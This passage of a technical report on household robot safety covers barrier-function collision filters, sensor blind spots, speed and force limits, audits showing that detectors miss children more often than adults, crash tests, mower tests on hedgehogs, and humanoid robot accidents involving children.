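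Novelty detectors and hazard models can each catch some hazards that the other misses. Suppose a hazard model catches 30% of hazards, roughly the recall of Seed-2.0-Pro, and its misses are independent of the novelty detector's. If the kitchen robot takes care whenever either one raises an alarm, it catches about 1.3 of the two daily hazards instead of 0.95, but it also has more false alarms. The hazard model must run on familiar scenes too, because if it runs only after a novelty alarm, it will almost never check the dishcloth on the stove.

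## Experiments with collision avoidance that needs no recognition

A robot can avoid bumping into something by detecting where it is, without identifying it or judging whether it is new or dangerous. Class-agnostic safety layers turn distance measurements into a map of occupied space, then limit how fast the robot may move towards anything on the map. The layers treat a garment bag, a pottery kiln and a toddler whom the classifier mistakes for a dog all as occupied space. Several teams published tests of these layers on physical robots in 2026.

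### From depth points to a safety function

Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, describe the whole chain for legged robots.

1. A lidar produces a cloud of points where its beams hit something. Software removes the points that belong to the floor or to the robot itself and projects the rest onto a flat grid.
2. The software blurs the grid, so clusters of points count for more than isolated ones. It then updates each cell's confidence, a number between 0 and 1, which grows where the blurred value passes a threshold and decays everywhere else.
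3. A cell becomes occupied when its confidence rises above an upper threshold and free when it falls below a lower one. The gap between the thresholds stops cells from flickering. The result is an occupancy map.
4. The software shrinks the free space to allow for the robot's own shape. It then computes a function h that is zero at the edge of the remaining space and positive inside it.
5. A filter uses h as a control barrier function (CBF) to correct the robot's commands, much as the filter of Brunke and colleagues does.

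The second and third steps greatly improve the map's coverage of moving objects. When the team rolled a ball through a scene, a map of raw points covered only 11% of the cells that were actually occupied. Adding only confidence values raised this to 25%, and the full method reached 98%.

The obvious choice for h is the distance to the nearest obstacle, but it isn't smooth. In a hallway two metres wide, that distance rises to one metre at the centre line and then abruptly starts to fall, so at the centre there is no single direction that leads away from the walls. The barrier condition needs such a direction. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore solve Poisson's equation,

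`∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² = f`

with h = 0 at the obstacles and f negative everywhere else. Across the hallway, with f = −1, the solution is h(x) = x(2 − x)/2. This is a smooth curve that is zero at both walls and 0.5 in the middle.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Online Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions with Local Occupancy Grid Maps*, use a similar equation from the physics of heat. They hold obstacles at a negative temperature and clearly safe areas at a positive one, and set each cell in between to the average of its four neighbours. Their software does this in milliseconds for a map of 40,000 cells. Both methods give one function for the whole map, so nobody has to define the boundaries between objects.

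### The barrier condition in one dimension

Suppose a robot rolls straight towards an unknown box and must stay 35 centimetres away from it. Let d be the distance to the box in metres and h = d − 0.35. With the simple choice α(h) = γh, the barrier condition that Brunke and colleagues use becomes

`ḣ ≥ −γh`

where γ is a gain that the designers choose. If the robot moves at speed v, h shrinks at the same rate, so ḣ = −v and the robot must obey

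`v ≤ γ(d − 0.35)`

With a gain of 1.5 per second, the speed limit falls steadily as the robot gets closer.

| Distance to the box | Highest speed allowed |
|---|---|
| 1.35 m | 1.50 m/s |
| 0.85 m | 0.75 m/s |
| 0.65 m | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.45 m | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.35 m | 0 |

A robot travelling at half a metre per second can continue unhindered until it is 68 centimetres from the box. After that, h, the remaining distance to the 35-centimetre line, shrinks exponentially, from 33 centimetres to about 7 after one second and less than 2 after two. In theory the robot keeps approaching the line without crossing it.

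With a higher gain, the robot starts to slow down later but must brake harder. With a gain of 5, it starts to slow down only 10 centimetres before the line and needs a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared. If its brakes are limited to 1 metre per second squared, it needs 12.5 centimetres to stop and crosses the line by 2.5 centimetres. The simple model behind the condition assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so designers have to choose a gain low enough for the real brakes.

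If the box is a toy cart rolling towards the robot at 0.3 metres per second, the cart's movement also shrinks h, and the condition becomes v ≤ γh − 0.3. With the gain back at 1.5 and the robot 10 centimetres outside the line, the highest allowed speed is −0.15 metres per second, so the robot must back away at 15 centimetres per second or faster. The software estimates the cart's effect on h by comparing successive maps.

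On an open floor, the condition restricts only movement that lowers h, so the robot can slide sideways past a garment bag. It can still freeze if the gap is too narrow.

### Balls, dogs and people in front of legged robots

Yamaguchi and colleagues run two filters in series. The slower one plans several steps ahead, assuming h will keep changing at its current rate. The faster one then applies the barrier condition to the first command of that plan. The team rolled dodgeballs at a four-legged Unitree Go2 carrying two lidars, and a yoga ball at a Unitree G1 humanoid. The table shows how often each robot avoided being hit.

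| Test | Planning filter only | Fast filter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, one ball at 1.0 m/s | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Go2, one ball at 1.5 m/s | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| Go2, two balls at 1.0 m/s | 70% | 40% | 90% |
| Go2, three balls at 1.5 m/s | 70% | 50% | 80% |
| G1, yoga ball at 1.1 m/s | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The planning filter updated too slowly to react to some balls. The fast filter tended to make the robot back away when it should have stepped aside, and the quicker balls caught up with it. The two filters together did at least as well as either one alone in every test.

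Yamaguchi and colleagues give a trial count only for another controller, which failed all ten of its runs. The percentages in the table would fit ten runs each, in which case even a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate of about 74%. The team also filmed the Go2 avoiding a pedestrian and a dog that was following it, and the G1 avoiding a person. These demonstrations have no count of successes and failures, but they show that the software can map a dog without recognizing it as one. Dogs and toddlers are more likely than a ball on a flat floor to change direction suddenly, so the assumption of steady change should hold less well in a home.

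### Protecting the whole arm

A flat map works for a robot's base, but an arm moves in three dimensions and can hit things with its elbow. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (Wilkinson, Bahati and colleagues, 2026) extends the Poisson method to three dimensions. It selects points on the arm's surface so that every part of the surface is within a distance r of a selected point, then enlarges all obstacles by r. If the selected points stay outside the enlarged obstacles, no part of the arm can touch a real obstacle.

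With r set to 10 centimetres, 30 points covered a seven-jointed Franka arm. Computing h for a million cells took about two milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. In a test with fixed obstacles, the arm moved back and forth between two positions more than 25 times in under four minutes, and h stayed positive. The value of h also stayed positive when a person tried to steer the arm into the obstacles.

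For moving obstacles, the team pushed a second robot arm with a ball attached into the first arm's workspace. They report that the first arm avoided it across the trials, but they don't say how many trials they ran. The software calculated the second arm's position from its joint sensors, and the team leaves maps made from three-dimensional camera data to future work. The tests are therefore good evidence for the geometry and control, but they don't test whether a depth camera would detect a toddler's hand in time. Wilkinson and colleagues also note that the lowest parts of the arm can't move out of the way, because the base is bolted down.

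### A hand that entered the obstacle model

The guarantee for h assumes that the motors follow the filtered commands accurately. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier*, add an allowance for tracking errors. For the robot and the box, it would change the condition to

`v ≤ γh − 1/ε`

where a larger ε means a smaller allowance. Suppose the robot always moves three centimetres per second faster than commanded. With ε = 30, the allowance is 3.3 centimetres per second, and the robot comes to rest about 2 millimetres outside the line. With ε = 50, the allowance is only two centimetres per second, and the robot ends up about 7 millimetres past the line.

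This effect was larger on TOCABI, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall and weighing 102 kilograms. A person controlled it remotely to move paper cups into a basket, with a small box in the way. With ε = 30, the person steered the hand towards the box four times, and the filter prevented a collision each time. With ε = 50, the hand entered the obstacle model in all three trials, by up to 8 centimetres, because the setting was too permissive for the robot's tracking errors.

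The 8 centimetres is the overlap between a sphere representing the hand and another representing the box. Lee and colleagues don't say whether the hand touched the real box. The box's sphere extended 6.5 centimetres beyond the middle of each side and 8.5 centimetres above the top, so contact probably depended on the direction of approach. The robot located the box from printed QR markers, so this test, too, leaves out depth sensing.

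In simulations with a robot 20% heavier than its software assumed, the same team found that a standard CBF without the allowance prevented only about half of the collisions, whatever the gain. With ε = 10, there were no collisions at gains up to 30, but at higher gains the commands jittered and collisions returned. Yamaguchi and colleagues use the same kind of allowance. They suggest that engineers who can't work out how accurately a robot tracks its commands start with a small gain and a small ε, then adjust them until the robot performs well enough, which makes the robot's safety depend on how well it is tuned.

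### Denying entry to unexplored space

The filters described so far restrict movement only near space that the map marks as occupied. Paudel, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots on Incrementally*, mark each map cell as free, occupied or unknown. They use one barrier to keep the robot away from obstacles and a second to keep it out of unexplored space. The second barrier is a default-deny policy for space, since the robot may enter only places that its sensors have shown to be free.

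If no velocity satisfies both barriers, the filter picks the one that breaks them least. The calculation is light enough for a Raspberry Pi.

The team flew a small drone through a hall three times. It never touched an obstacle, but low batteries or a nervous operator ended some runs early. In the third run, the drone's centre came within 25 centimetres of an obstacle, although the barrier was set at 35 centimetres. The drone has a radius of 22 centimetres, so its edge was three centimetres from the obstacle.

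The second barrier fell below zero in all three runs, to −0.42, −0.97 and −0.72. By the team's formula, −0.97 corresponds to a position about 70 centimetres inside unexplored space. This happened possibly because a drone with only a forward-facing camera takes off with unmapped space close behind it, and the proof covers only flights that start on the safe side of both barriers. The drone hit nothing in the three flights, which is encouraging but doesn't show that it stayed out of unexplored space.

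Paudel and colleagues also vary the gain of the second barrier, from 1.0 where the surroundings are mapped to 0.2 where much is unknown. They describe the lower gain as a relaxation that helps the drone explore. In the one-dimensional condition, though, a lower gain limits the robot to a slower approach. It is more lenient only after the robot has crossed the line, when the filter pushes the robot back less firmly.

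Robot arms can apply the same policy to space they can't see. *UniManip* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) plans an arm's movements from a single depth camera on its wrist. If a cell of space is occupied, the software treats every cell below it as blocked, so the gripper won't swing through the hidden space under a basket's rim. With this planner, collisions with edges fell from 38.9% to 5.6%, while the average success rate dropped by only one percentage point. In a kitchen, however, the rule would also stop the arm from reaching a bowl on the lower of two shelves.

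### What depth sensors and maps miss

A lidar beam can pass through a glass door and measure the wall behind it. A mirror reflects the beam, so the sensor places the reflected furniture behind the mirror and registers the space up to that furniture as open. Stereo depth cameras compare two views, and a polished pan shows a different reflection in each, which causes gaps or wrong distances.

The unexplored-space barrier helps with only some of these errors. If the glass produces no measurement, the cells behind it remain unknown and the robot stays out. But if the sensor measures the wall behind the glass, the map marks the space in between as free, and both barriers let the robot drive into the door.

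A robot can miss thin objects for several reasons. At three metres, lidar beams one degree apart have gaps of about five centimetres between them, so a lamp cord can hang in a gap. If one beam does hit the cord, the blurring that removes noise may also remove that isolated point. *ANCHOR* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) chooses where a home robot should park by averaging a collision penalty over all measured points. If 20 points out of 10,000 belong to a cord, they carry 0.2% of the weight in that average.

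The software removes the floor's points from the map, and pets and small children are often close to the floor. If it discarded everything below five centimetres, for example, a cat's tail or a toddler's fingers would be missing from the map. An animal that is curled up, half under a blanket or constantly moving is also harder to map than a ball.

Obstacles can also vanish from the map when something blocks the robot's view. In the method of Yamaguchi and colleagues, a cell with too few detections loses confidence whether it is empty or hidden. If confidence decays exponentially from 1 at a rate of one per second and a cell counts as free at 0.3, a dog that goes behind a laundry basket would disappear from the map after about 1.2 seconds.

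### Contact and hazards at a distance

To pick up a mug, the gripper must enter the space that the filter keeps it out of, so the filter needs an exception. Liu and colleagues plan collision-free paths for moving the gripper from place to place and use separate commands for pulling, pushing and twisting. But to make an exception for a mug that someone is holding, the robot must distinguish the mug's cells from those of the person's hand, which requires recognition.

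Some hazards involve no collision. A pan of hot oil can burn someone 35 centimetres away if it spills, and braking hard to obey the filter makes a spill more likely. Oil spilled on the floor is so flat that the software removes it along with the floor. Rules about such hazards require recognizing the objects, as in the work of Brunke and colleagues.

Of the three incidents in the kitchen, the layer helps most with the toddler. It treats her as occupied space whatever the classifier calls her, so the robot stops as she crawls up to its base and backs away if it has room. It won't put the knife down, because `person_near` is still false. The layer may also not count the knife as part of the robot's body. Wilkinson and colleagues cover the surface of the arm with points, and designers would have to add points for each tool the arm holds. Without them, the filter could keep the gripper away from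 the toddler while a 20-centimetre blade touched her.

The layer treats the mandoline slicer the same as a chopping board. If the designers have included held objects in the body model, the blade won't touch the person at the table. But the robot may still put the slicer down next to them with the blade facing up, or hold it where they can reach for it.

The dog on the stairs is protected if the sensor has a clear view of it and the software doesn't filter it out along with the steps. If the laundry basket blocks the view, a map that gradually marks hidden cells as free allows the robot to go down, whereas the unexplored-space barrier keeps it at the top. But the barrier fails if the robot mapped the stairs before the dog lay down and still counts them as explored. None of the hardware tests involved stairs.

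### Limits on speed and force

A speed limit needs even less information than a map, because the robot only has to measure its own movement. It therefore still works for a glass door, a cord or a cat that the sensors missed. It doesn't prevent the collision but makes it gentler. If a robot of mass m hits a person who is braced against a wall, and the body gives way like a spring of stiffness k, the peak force is

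`F = v√(mk)`

For a 40-kilogram robot and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, both chosen for illustration, the force is 500 newtons at half a metre per second and 100 newtons at a tenth of a metre per second. This calculation does not cover how badly a given impact hurts a child or an animal. Limiting the robot to the lower speed lengthens a ten-metre trip from 20 seconds to 100.

A force limit stops the motors when the robot pushes harder than a set amount. It can prevent the robot from crushing someone against a cupboard, but it acts only after contact, when a heavy robot still has momentum. It may also prevent useful work. For example, a robot limited to 50 newtons can't open a sticking drawer that takes 60.

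Neither limit protects much against blades, because cutting depends on pressure. A flat fingertip of two square centimetres pressing with a force of 20 newtons exerts 0.1 newtons per square millimetre. With the same force, a blade edge one centimetre long and 0.02 millimetres wide exerts 100 newtons per square millimetre, a thousand times as much. A force limit low enough to make the slicer safe would probably leave the robot too weak to slice a carrot.

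| Situation | Distance filter | Speed limit | Force limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot rolls towards an undetected glass door | No effect | Gentler impact | Stops pushing after contact |
| Arm pins a person against a cupboard | Prevents it if the map is right | Slower squeeze | Caps the squeeze |
| Held blade touches skin | Prevents it if the body model includes the blade | Little help | Little help |
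| Hot oil spills from a pan | No protection | Fewer spills from braking | No effect |

### Stops and speed limits in ISO 13482

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for personal care robots, which include mobile robots that do chores. Its 2014 edition treats protective stops and speed control as safety functions. A protective stop halts the robot to prevent harm and lets it resume its task afterwards, unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. Manufacturers must provide the stops their risk assessment shows are necessary and keep the robot below speeds that would pose an unacceptable risk.

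The 2014 edition doesn't set a single safe speed for household robots. It excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres per hour, but that limit only defines the standard's scope and is far too fast for a kitchen. The edition also requires safety functions to be reliable enough for the risk they control. None of the hardware studies above reports an assessment against this requirement, and a filter that runs on a hobby computer or a gaming graphics card might not meet it. ISO later began a revision that widens the scope to service robots in general, so manufacturers need to check which edition applies.

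A manufacturer that follows the standard still has to identify the hazards before choosing the stops and speeds. A team that never thinks of mandoline slicers could set a speed limit that is sensible for an empty-handed robot but too high for one carrying an exposed blade.

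## Audits, crash tests and accident reports on children, animals and unusual bodies

Rules about people, such as the knife rule, protect only those the detector labels as people. Researchers have measured how often detectors miss children, and others have tested what happens when a robot hits a child or an animal.

### Children in street photographs

Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, checked 33 published detectors against photographs of people in streets and other urban places. He marked each of the 589 people as a child or an adult and compared the miss rates, meaning the share of each group that a detector failed to find. Children had the higher miss rate with 27 of the 33 detectors, including all 24 of the most accurate ones. For those 24, the children's miss rate averaged 1.4 times the adults', a gap of about seven percentage points. (The paper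 gives the gap as "0.07 percentage points", but with a ratio of 1.4 the figure must be a proportion.)

Only about 41 of the people, or 7%, were children. Each missed child adds about 2.4 points to the children's miss rate, so the gap amounts to roughly three children. The difference was statistically significant across the 33 detectors (p = 0.043), but that shows only that the detectors gave similar results on these photographs. Most of them could have missed the same few children because of odd poses.

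In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a much larger sample, with 591 children and 19,524 adults in four collections of street images. They tested eight deep-learning detectors. Deep learning had by then replaced most of the methods in Brandão's audit. The table shows four of the detectors and the average of all eight.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in percentage points |
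|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

The detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults (the paper's summary writes this as "20.14% higher"), which means they missed children about 85% more often. The gap was significant at the 5% level in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. It grew in the dark, when the detectors missed 63% of children and 38% of adults.

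A detector with a small gap between its miss rates for children and adults can still be unsafe for children. CSP had the smallest gap of the eight detectors but missed half of the children, while Faster R-CNN missed about a quarter. Brandão makes a similar point about the most accurate detector in his audit. Its miss rate was almost twice as high for children as for adults, but it still found more children than the next-best detector did.

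Children made up only 3% of the people in the larger audit, so missing many of them barely changes the overall miss rate. If the average rates applied to everyone in the audit, the detectors would miss 24.3% of people, compared with 23.8% of adults. A manufacturer that checked only the overall figure would not notice that its detector missed 44% of children.

### From the street to the living-room floor

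Both audits used street images, so their miss rates don't transfer directly to homes. Li and colleagues counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly visible. They think detectors miss children partly because children take up fewer pixels. That should matter less indoors, since a toddler two metres from the camera appears ten times as tall as one at 20 metres.

Other causes probably matter more indoors. Brandão suggests that detectors have learned what adults look like, because most of the training photographs show adults, and that children are harder to detect because they run, play and bend down. At home, children also crawl, lie under tables and hide behind sofas. The miss rate in a living room could be higher or lower than in the street.

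The height of the camera matters too. *Omobot* (Ahamad, Ataei and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot, built for less than $700, that searches a home for an older person and sends an email if the person has fallen. Its camera is 15 centimetres above the floor, but its detector, YOLOv8-Pose, learned from photographs taken mostly from standing height. A camera 1.5 metres up and two metres away looks down at someone on the floor at an angle of about 37 degrees, so most of the body is visible. At a height of 15 centimetres, the angle is only about 4 degrees, and if the person's feet point towards the robot, they may hide most of the rest of the body.

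The team warps each image to resemble the view from 1.5 metres. The calculation moves every pixel according to

`α u₂ = H u₁`

where u₁ is the pixel's old position, u₂ its new one, H a 3 × 3 matrix and α a scale factor. One matrix is exact only for points on a single flat surface, and a body isn't flat. The software therefore tries surfaces at several distances and keeps the image in which the detector is most confident that it has found a person. The paper reports that this improved fall detection by 6% with the smallest version of the detector and by 12% with a large one. Viewpoint must therefore have caused some of the errors, but warping can't restore parts of the body that the feet hide.

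Beyer, Hermans and Leibe (2016) explain in *DROW* that wheelchairs and walkers change a person's appearance in both camera images and laser scans, so ordinary detectors find their users less reliably. These users also have more trouble getting out of a robot's way.

The team built a detector for wheelchairs and walkers that uses a laser scanner 37 centimetres above the floor. The scanner sends a beam every half degree, so a wheelchair 1.2 metres across reflects about 70 beams at two metres but only 14 at ten metres. To prevent distance from changing an object's apparent size, the software cuts out a window of fixed real-world width around each laser point and converts it to 48 values. A neural network then classifies the window as wheelchair, walker or background, and estimates the centre of any wheelchair or walker. The software reports a detection where many of these estimates agree.

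Beyer and colleagues recorded more than ten hours of scans in a care home, with one person moving around in a wheelchair or with a walker the whole time to provide enough examples. The detector trained on these scans clearly outperformed an earlier one in a part of the building left out of its training data and on another team's recordings. This is good evidence that adding the right examples helps. But someone first had to notice that wheelchair users were missing, and the detector still has no class for crutches or prams.

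A single horizontal laser also misses anything lower than its beam. A scanner 37 centimetres above the floor will not detect a sleeping cat or a person lying flat whose body is 25 centimetres thick.

### Missed people and a stopping rule

In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, Taiwo and Ekechi (2026) calculated how missed detections affect a robot that stops when somebody comes too close. They placed simulated, stationary robots among pedestrians in videos filmed from above. The detector, a larger model from the same family as the smallest one in *Omobot*, found 43% of the people in one scene and 26% in the other.

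The simulated robot was supposed to stop whenever a person was within 50 centimetres. If the detector found nobody, the robot carried on, as a shield does under the closed-world assumption. Even with the team's most accurate way of estimating positions, the robot failed to stop in 57% of dangerous cases in the first scene and 78% in the second. Missed detections were the largest cause of these failures.

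Taiwo and Ekechi also tested a more cautious rule, which ignores depth and considers only how far a person is to the robot's left or right in the camera's view. This sideways distance is never greater than the true distance, so with perfect information the rule never misses a danger. But at the same 50-centimetre threshold, only 7.5% to 20% of its stops were necessary, depending on the scene. With the real detector, it still missed 39% of dangerous cases in the first scene and 71% in the second, because no distance rule can react to a person the detector has not found.

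Results would probably be better than these percentages for an adult standing in front of a household robot, since the people in the videos were small and seen from above. The team did not compare children with adults.

### Crash tests with child and adult dummies

When a robot fails to detect someone, the consequences depend on the person's size. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a wheeled robot into standing dummies. The child dummy was one metre tall and weighed 15 kilograms, and the adult dummy was 1.8 metres tall and weighed 81.5 kilograms. The robot weighed 60 kilograms without a passenger and 133 kilograms with a dummy passenger.

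| Estimated injury risk | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 3.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child: serious head injury | Very low | Very low | 14% |
| Child: serious chest injury, 60 kg robot | No significant risk | No significant risk | 32% |
| Child: serious chest injury, 133 kg robot | No significant risk | No significant risk | 51% |
| Adult: broken shin bone | 8% | 15% | 33% |

The injuries differ because the same robot hits an adult's lower legs but a small child's chest or head. At 3.1 metres per second, the child also had a 20% risk of a serious neck injury. The paper uses that speed, about six times the kitchen robot's half metre per second, to represent a fast robot meeting a person who is walking towards it.

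Making a heavy robot somewhat lighter would do little to protect a child's head. When two free objects collide, the severity depends on their reduced mass,

`μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)`

which is always less than the smaller of the two masses. The dummy's head weighs 2.7 kilograms. If it moves freely, μ is 2.4 kilograms for a 20-kilogram robot and 2.6 for a 133-kilogram one. This fits the team's simulations, in which the robot's mass made little difference above 20 kilograms. Mass matters much more if the child is trapped against a wall. In the simulations, covering the robot in rubber reduced the head-injury score by up to 93%.

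Lower speed greatly reduced the risk from the impact itself, but falls after slow collisions were about as dangerous as falls after fast ones. In one of three adult falls and seven of 14 child falls, hitting the concrete floor carried a more than 50% risk of a serious head injury. The dummies could not try to regain their balance, so the tests don't show how often a collision would make a real person fall.

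The safe speed is also unclear. The simulations suggest that a blow to the head at 0.15 metres per second could give a child under 18 kilograms a concussion. That is hard to reconcile with the physical tests, where head-injury scores were very low at one metre per second, although those tests couldn't assess injuries inside the head. The tests also didn't include anyone crawling, sitting or lying down. The robot could roll over the hand of a toddler on the floor or trap her against a cupboard, although she would have less far to fall.

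Missed detections compound children's greater physical vulnerability. Suppose a robot misses children 1.85 times as often as adults, as in the larger audit, and a collision is twice as likely to injure a child. Each encounter is then 3.7 times as likely to injure a child as an adult, even before allowing for how often toddlers approach robots.

### Robotic mowers and hedgehogs

Robotic lawn mowers are a useful test of safety around animals, because they carry blades and already work at homes without supervision. In *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* (2021), Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues ran 18 models into dead hedgehogs from rehabilitation centres. They tested each model on hedgehogs of four sizes in three positions, making 216 tests in all, and graded the results.

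- **0:** The mower turns away without touching the animal.
- **1:** It nudges the animal and turns away.
- **2:** It flips or partly lifts the animal and turns away.
- **3:** It drives onto the animal without breaking the skin.
- **4:** It wounds the animal.
- **A:** It passes over a juvenile and leaves no visible injury.

No mower, including those with cameras or ultrasonic sensors, scored a grade of 0 in any test. Some turned away after a light touch, while others inflicted wounds that would have killed a live hedgehog. The table gives results for six models and omits tests graded A.

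| Mower | Blades | Tests counted | Drove onto the animal (3 or 4) | Wounded it (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardena Sileno Life | Pivoting | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Husqvarna Automower 450X | Pivoting | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Worx Landroid L | Pivoting | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Stiga Autoclip 530 SG | Fixed | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Stihl iMow 422PC | Fixed | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Honda Miimo HRM 3000 | Pivoting | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The Stiga and Honda mowers both drove onto the hedgehog in every counted test, but the Honda wounded it four times as often. Mowers have to stop their blades when something lifts the mower's body, and the Stiga's blades usually stopped in time. A safety function that reacts to contact can therefore prevent an injury even when detection fails completely, though it did not do so reliably in these tests.

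Size made a large difference. Rasmussen and colleagues report that no mower detected the juveniles, which weighed less than 200 grams, though their counts suggest an exception or two, since at least two models turned away after touching a juvenile. In 36 of the 54 tests with juveniles, the animal fitted beneath the blades and had no visible injury. The team had set every mower to its greatest cutting height to spare the grass, and lower blades might have injured some of those juveniles.

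Mowers with some simple mechanical features wounded the animal less often. Mowers with pivoting blades, which fold away when they hit something hard, wounded it in 14% of counted tests, compared with 54% for fixed blades. Mowers with skid plates, which shield the blades from below, wounded it in one test out of 38. But the models differed in many ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of each feature. For example, mowers with dedicated collision sensors caused more wounds than those that detect collisions from the current in their wheel motors, but the sensors themselves seem unlikely to be the cause.

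The tests took place in daylight on flat lawns, and a live hedgehog might curl up or run away. Hedgehogs can run at up to 50 metres a minute, while Husqvarna lists top speeds of 21 to 39 metres a minute for its mowers. The study therefore shows what a mower can do to an animal that does not move, but not how many hedgehogs mowers injure. An indoor robot would be more likely to recognise a dog, which is larger and more common in training photographs.

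### Accidents and their causes

Accident reports describe real injuries but often leave the cause uncertain. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Brandão, citing a newspaper report, attributes the crash to a low-confidence detection. In such a detection, unlike a complete miss, the sensors register the person but the software may not respond.

Unstable labels could cause a similar failure in a home. Suppose a man is pushing an empty wheelchair, and the detector's label for the pair alternates between "person" and "chair" from one frame to the next. If the designers programmed the robot to set `person_near` only after three "person" frames in a row, to avoid false alarms, it would never set `person_near` for him. If the software also starts a new track whenever the label changes, it can't work out how fast he is approaching. The designers could instead set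 `person_near` after a single "person" frame and hold it briefly, as with the slicer, and keep one track for the object whatever its label. The robot would then sometimes put its knife down when only a chair was nearby.

Humanoid robots injured several people at public shows in China in 2025 and 2026. On 1 June 2026, a robot performing martial arts kicked a boy in the stomach at an amusement park in Xinjiang. His mother said he was not seriously hurt. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536*, the robot was probably a Unitree G1 and the exact cause of the kick was not established, so it is unclear whether the robot's perception failed.

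There is some evidence of human error. *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), from Taiwan's Liberty Times, cites mainland media reports that the person in charge of the park was controlling the robot when it kicked a boy during a martial arts performance. Video showed no cordon around the robot. If that account is right, a better person detector would have helped only if the robot's software could override its operator.

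In November 2025, a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, and she lost four teeth. City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her* reports that a staff member was operating the robot by remote control. The museum said he had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot incorrectly. The girl's mother also blamed the lack of barriers. In the original Chinese report, 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落 赔偿金额中未来美容修复成争议焦点* (2026), she said nobody had given her the operating logs, the operator's training records or an investigation report.

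Accident reports can also present an assumed cause as fact. In March 2026, a dancing humanoid robot hit a boy in the face in Shaanxi. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated, attributes the injury to a robot that "failed to detect the child", but a robot that replays a fixed dance may have no software for detecting people. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot's Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026) describes a cordoned-off area with the child standing nearby, so the cordon did not keep him out of reach.

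*5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (中国新闻周刊 [China Newsweek], 2026) describes another case, from February 2026, in which a humanoid left its planned path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an older person. The magazine links these accidents to missing barriers, casual training and a lack of common rules for shows. A manager at one amusement park told the magazine that anyone who could afford a robot could enter the business.

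Investigators would need the robot's logs to establish that perception caused an accident. The logs could show whether a person detector was running, what labels it produced, who or what commanded the movement, and whether the robot tried to stop. Video alone would not be enough, because a kick looks the same whether the detector missed the child, the robot had no rule about children, or an operator pressed the wrong button.

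Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these accident reports, because nobody has counted the shows that ended without injury. The number of articles doesn't show how many accidents happened either. The AI Incident Database lists 27 reports about a single event in 2016, when a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping mall. Accidents in private homes may never be reported publicly, because there may be no bystander with a phone, and a family whose robot bruises a toddler or runs over the cat's tail may tell only the manufacturer.

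## Trials in real homes and how often the unexpected occurs

Trials in homes record uneventful runs as well as failures, so they can give rates, which accident reports can't. The most useful rate for a shield would be how often a robot meets an object or situation that its designers never considered. No published study appears to have measured this, per hour of operation or per home. Trials instead report how many tasks the robot completed and, in some cases, why it failed at the others.

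A success rate reveals little about encounters with unlisted things, because a robot can complete its task while doing something dangerous. If it carries a mandoline slicer past someone at the table and puts it in the right drawer, the trial counts as a success. To count these encounters, a team would have to compare everything the robot passed or handled, including things that caused no trouble, with a fixed list.

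### Fetching and tidying in unfamiliar homes

*OK-Robot* (2024) describes a robot that picks up a named object and drops it in a named place. The team scanned each room in under a minute, and the software built a map it could search by words. In 171 runs across 10 homes, the robot succeeded 58.5% of the time. The most common cause of failure was that the software retrieved the wrong object from its map (9.3% of cases), followed by a difficult gripper position (8.0%) and hardware problems (7.5%).

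Some wrong retrievals depended on how the object was described. The software failed to find a "grey eye glass box" but found the "grey eyeglass box". It also missed the "red insecticide" but found the same can when asked for "red spray on brown shelf". If a shield had relied on this search to set a proposition about insecticide, the proposition would have stayed false even with the can in plain view.

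The map in *OK-Robot* doesn't change after the scan, although people move things around all day. *DynaMem* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) lets the robot update its map as it works. The robot adds points for new objects and deletes old points when the camera can see through the place where they were. In laboratory rooms where the team kept moving the objects, the robot completed 70% of 30 requests, compared with 30% for *OK-Robot*.

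The team then took the robot to two New York apartments, where it succeeded in 9 of 17 runs. Four of the eight failures happened during navigation, three while the robot was handling the object and one while it was putting the object down. Two of the navigation failures were perception failures, in which the robot didn't find its target or confused it with something else. In the other two, it stopped in a poor position for reaching. Perception failures therefore occurred in about 12% of runs, but with only 17 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 36%.

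Depth measurements are noisy, so in Liu and colleagues' map everything lower than 20 centimetres counts as floor that the robot may drive over. That could include a sleeping cat. This problem would show up in the success rate only if a cat happened to lie in the robot's way.

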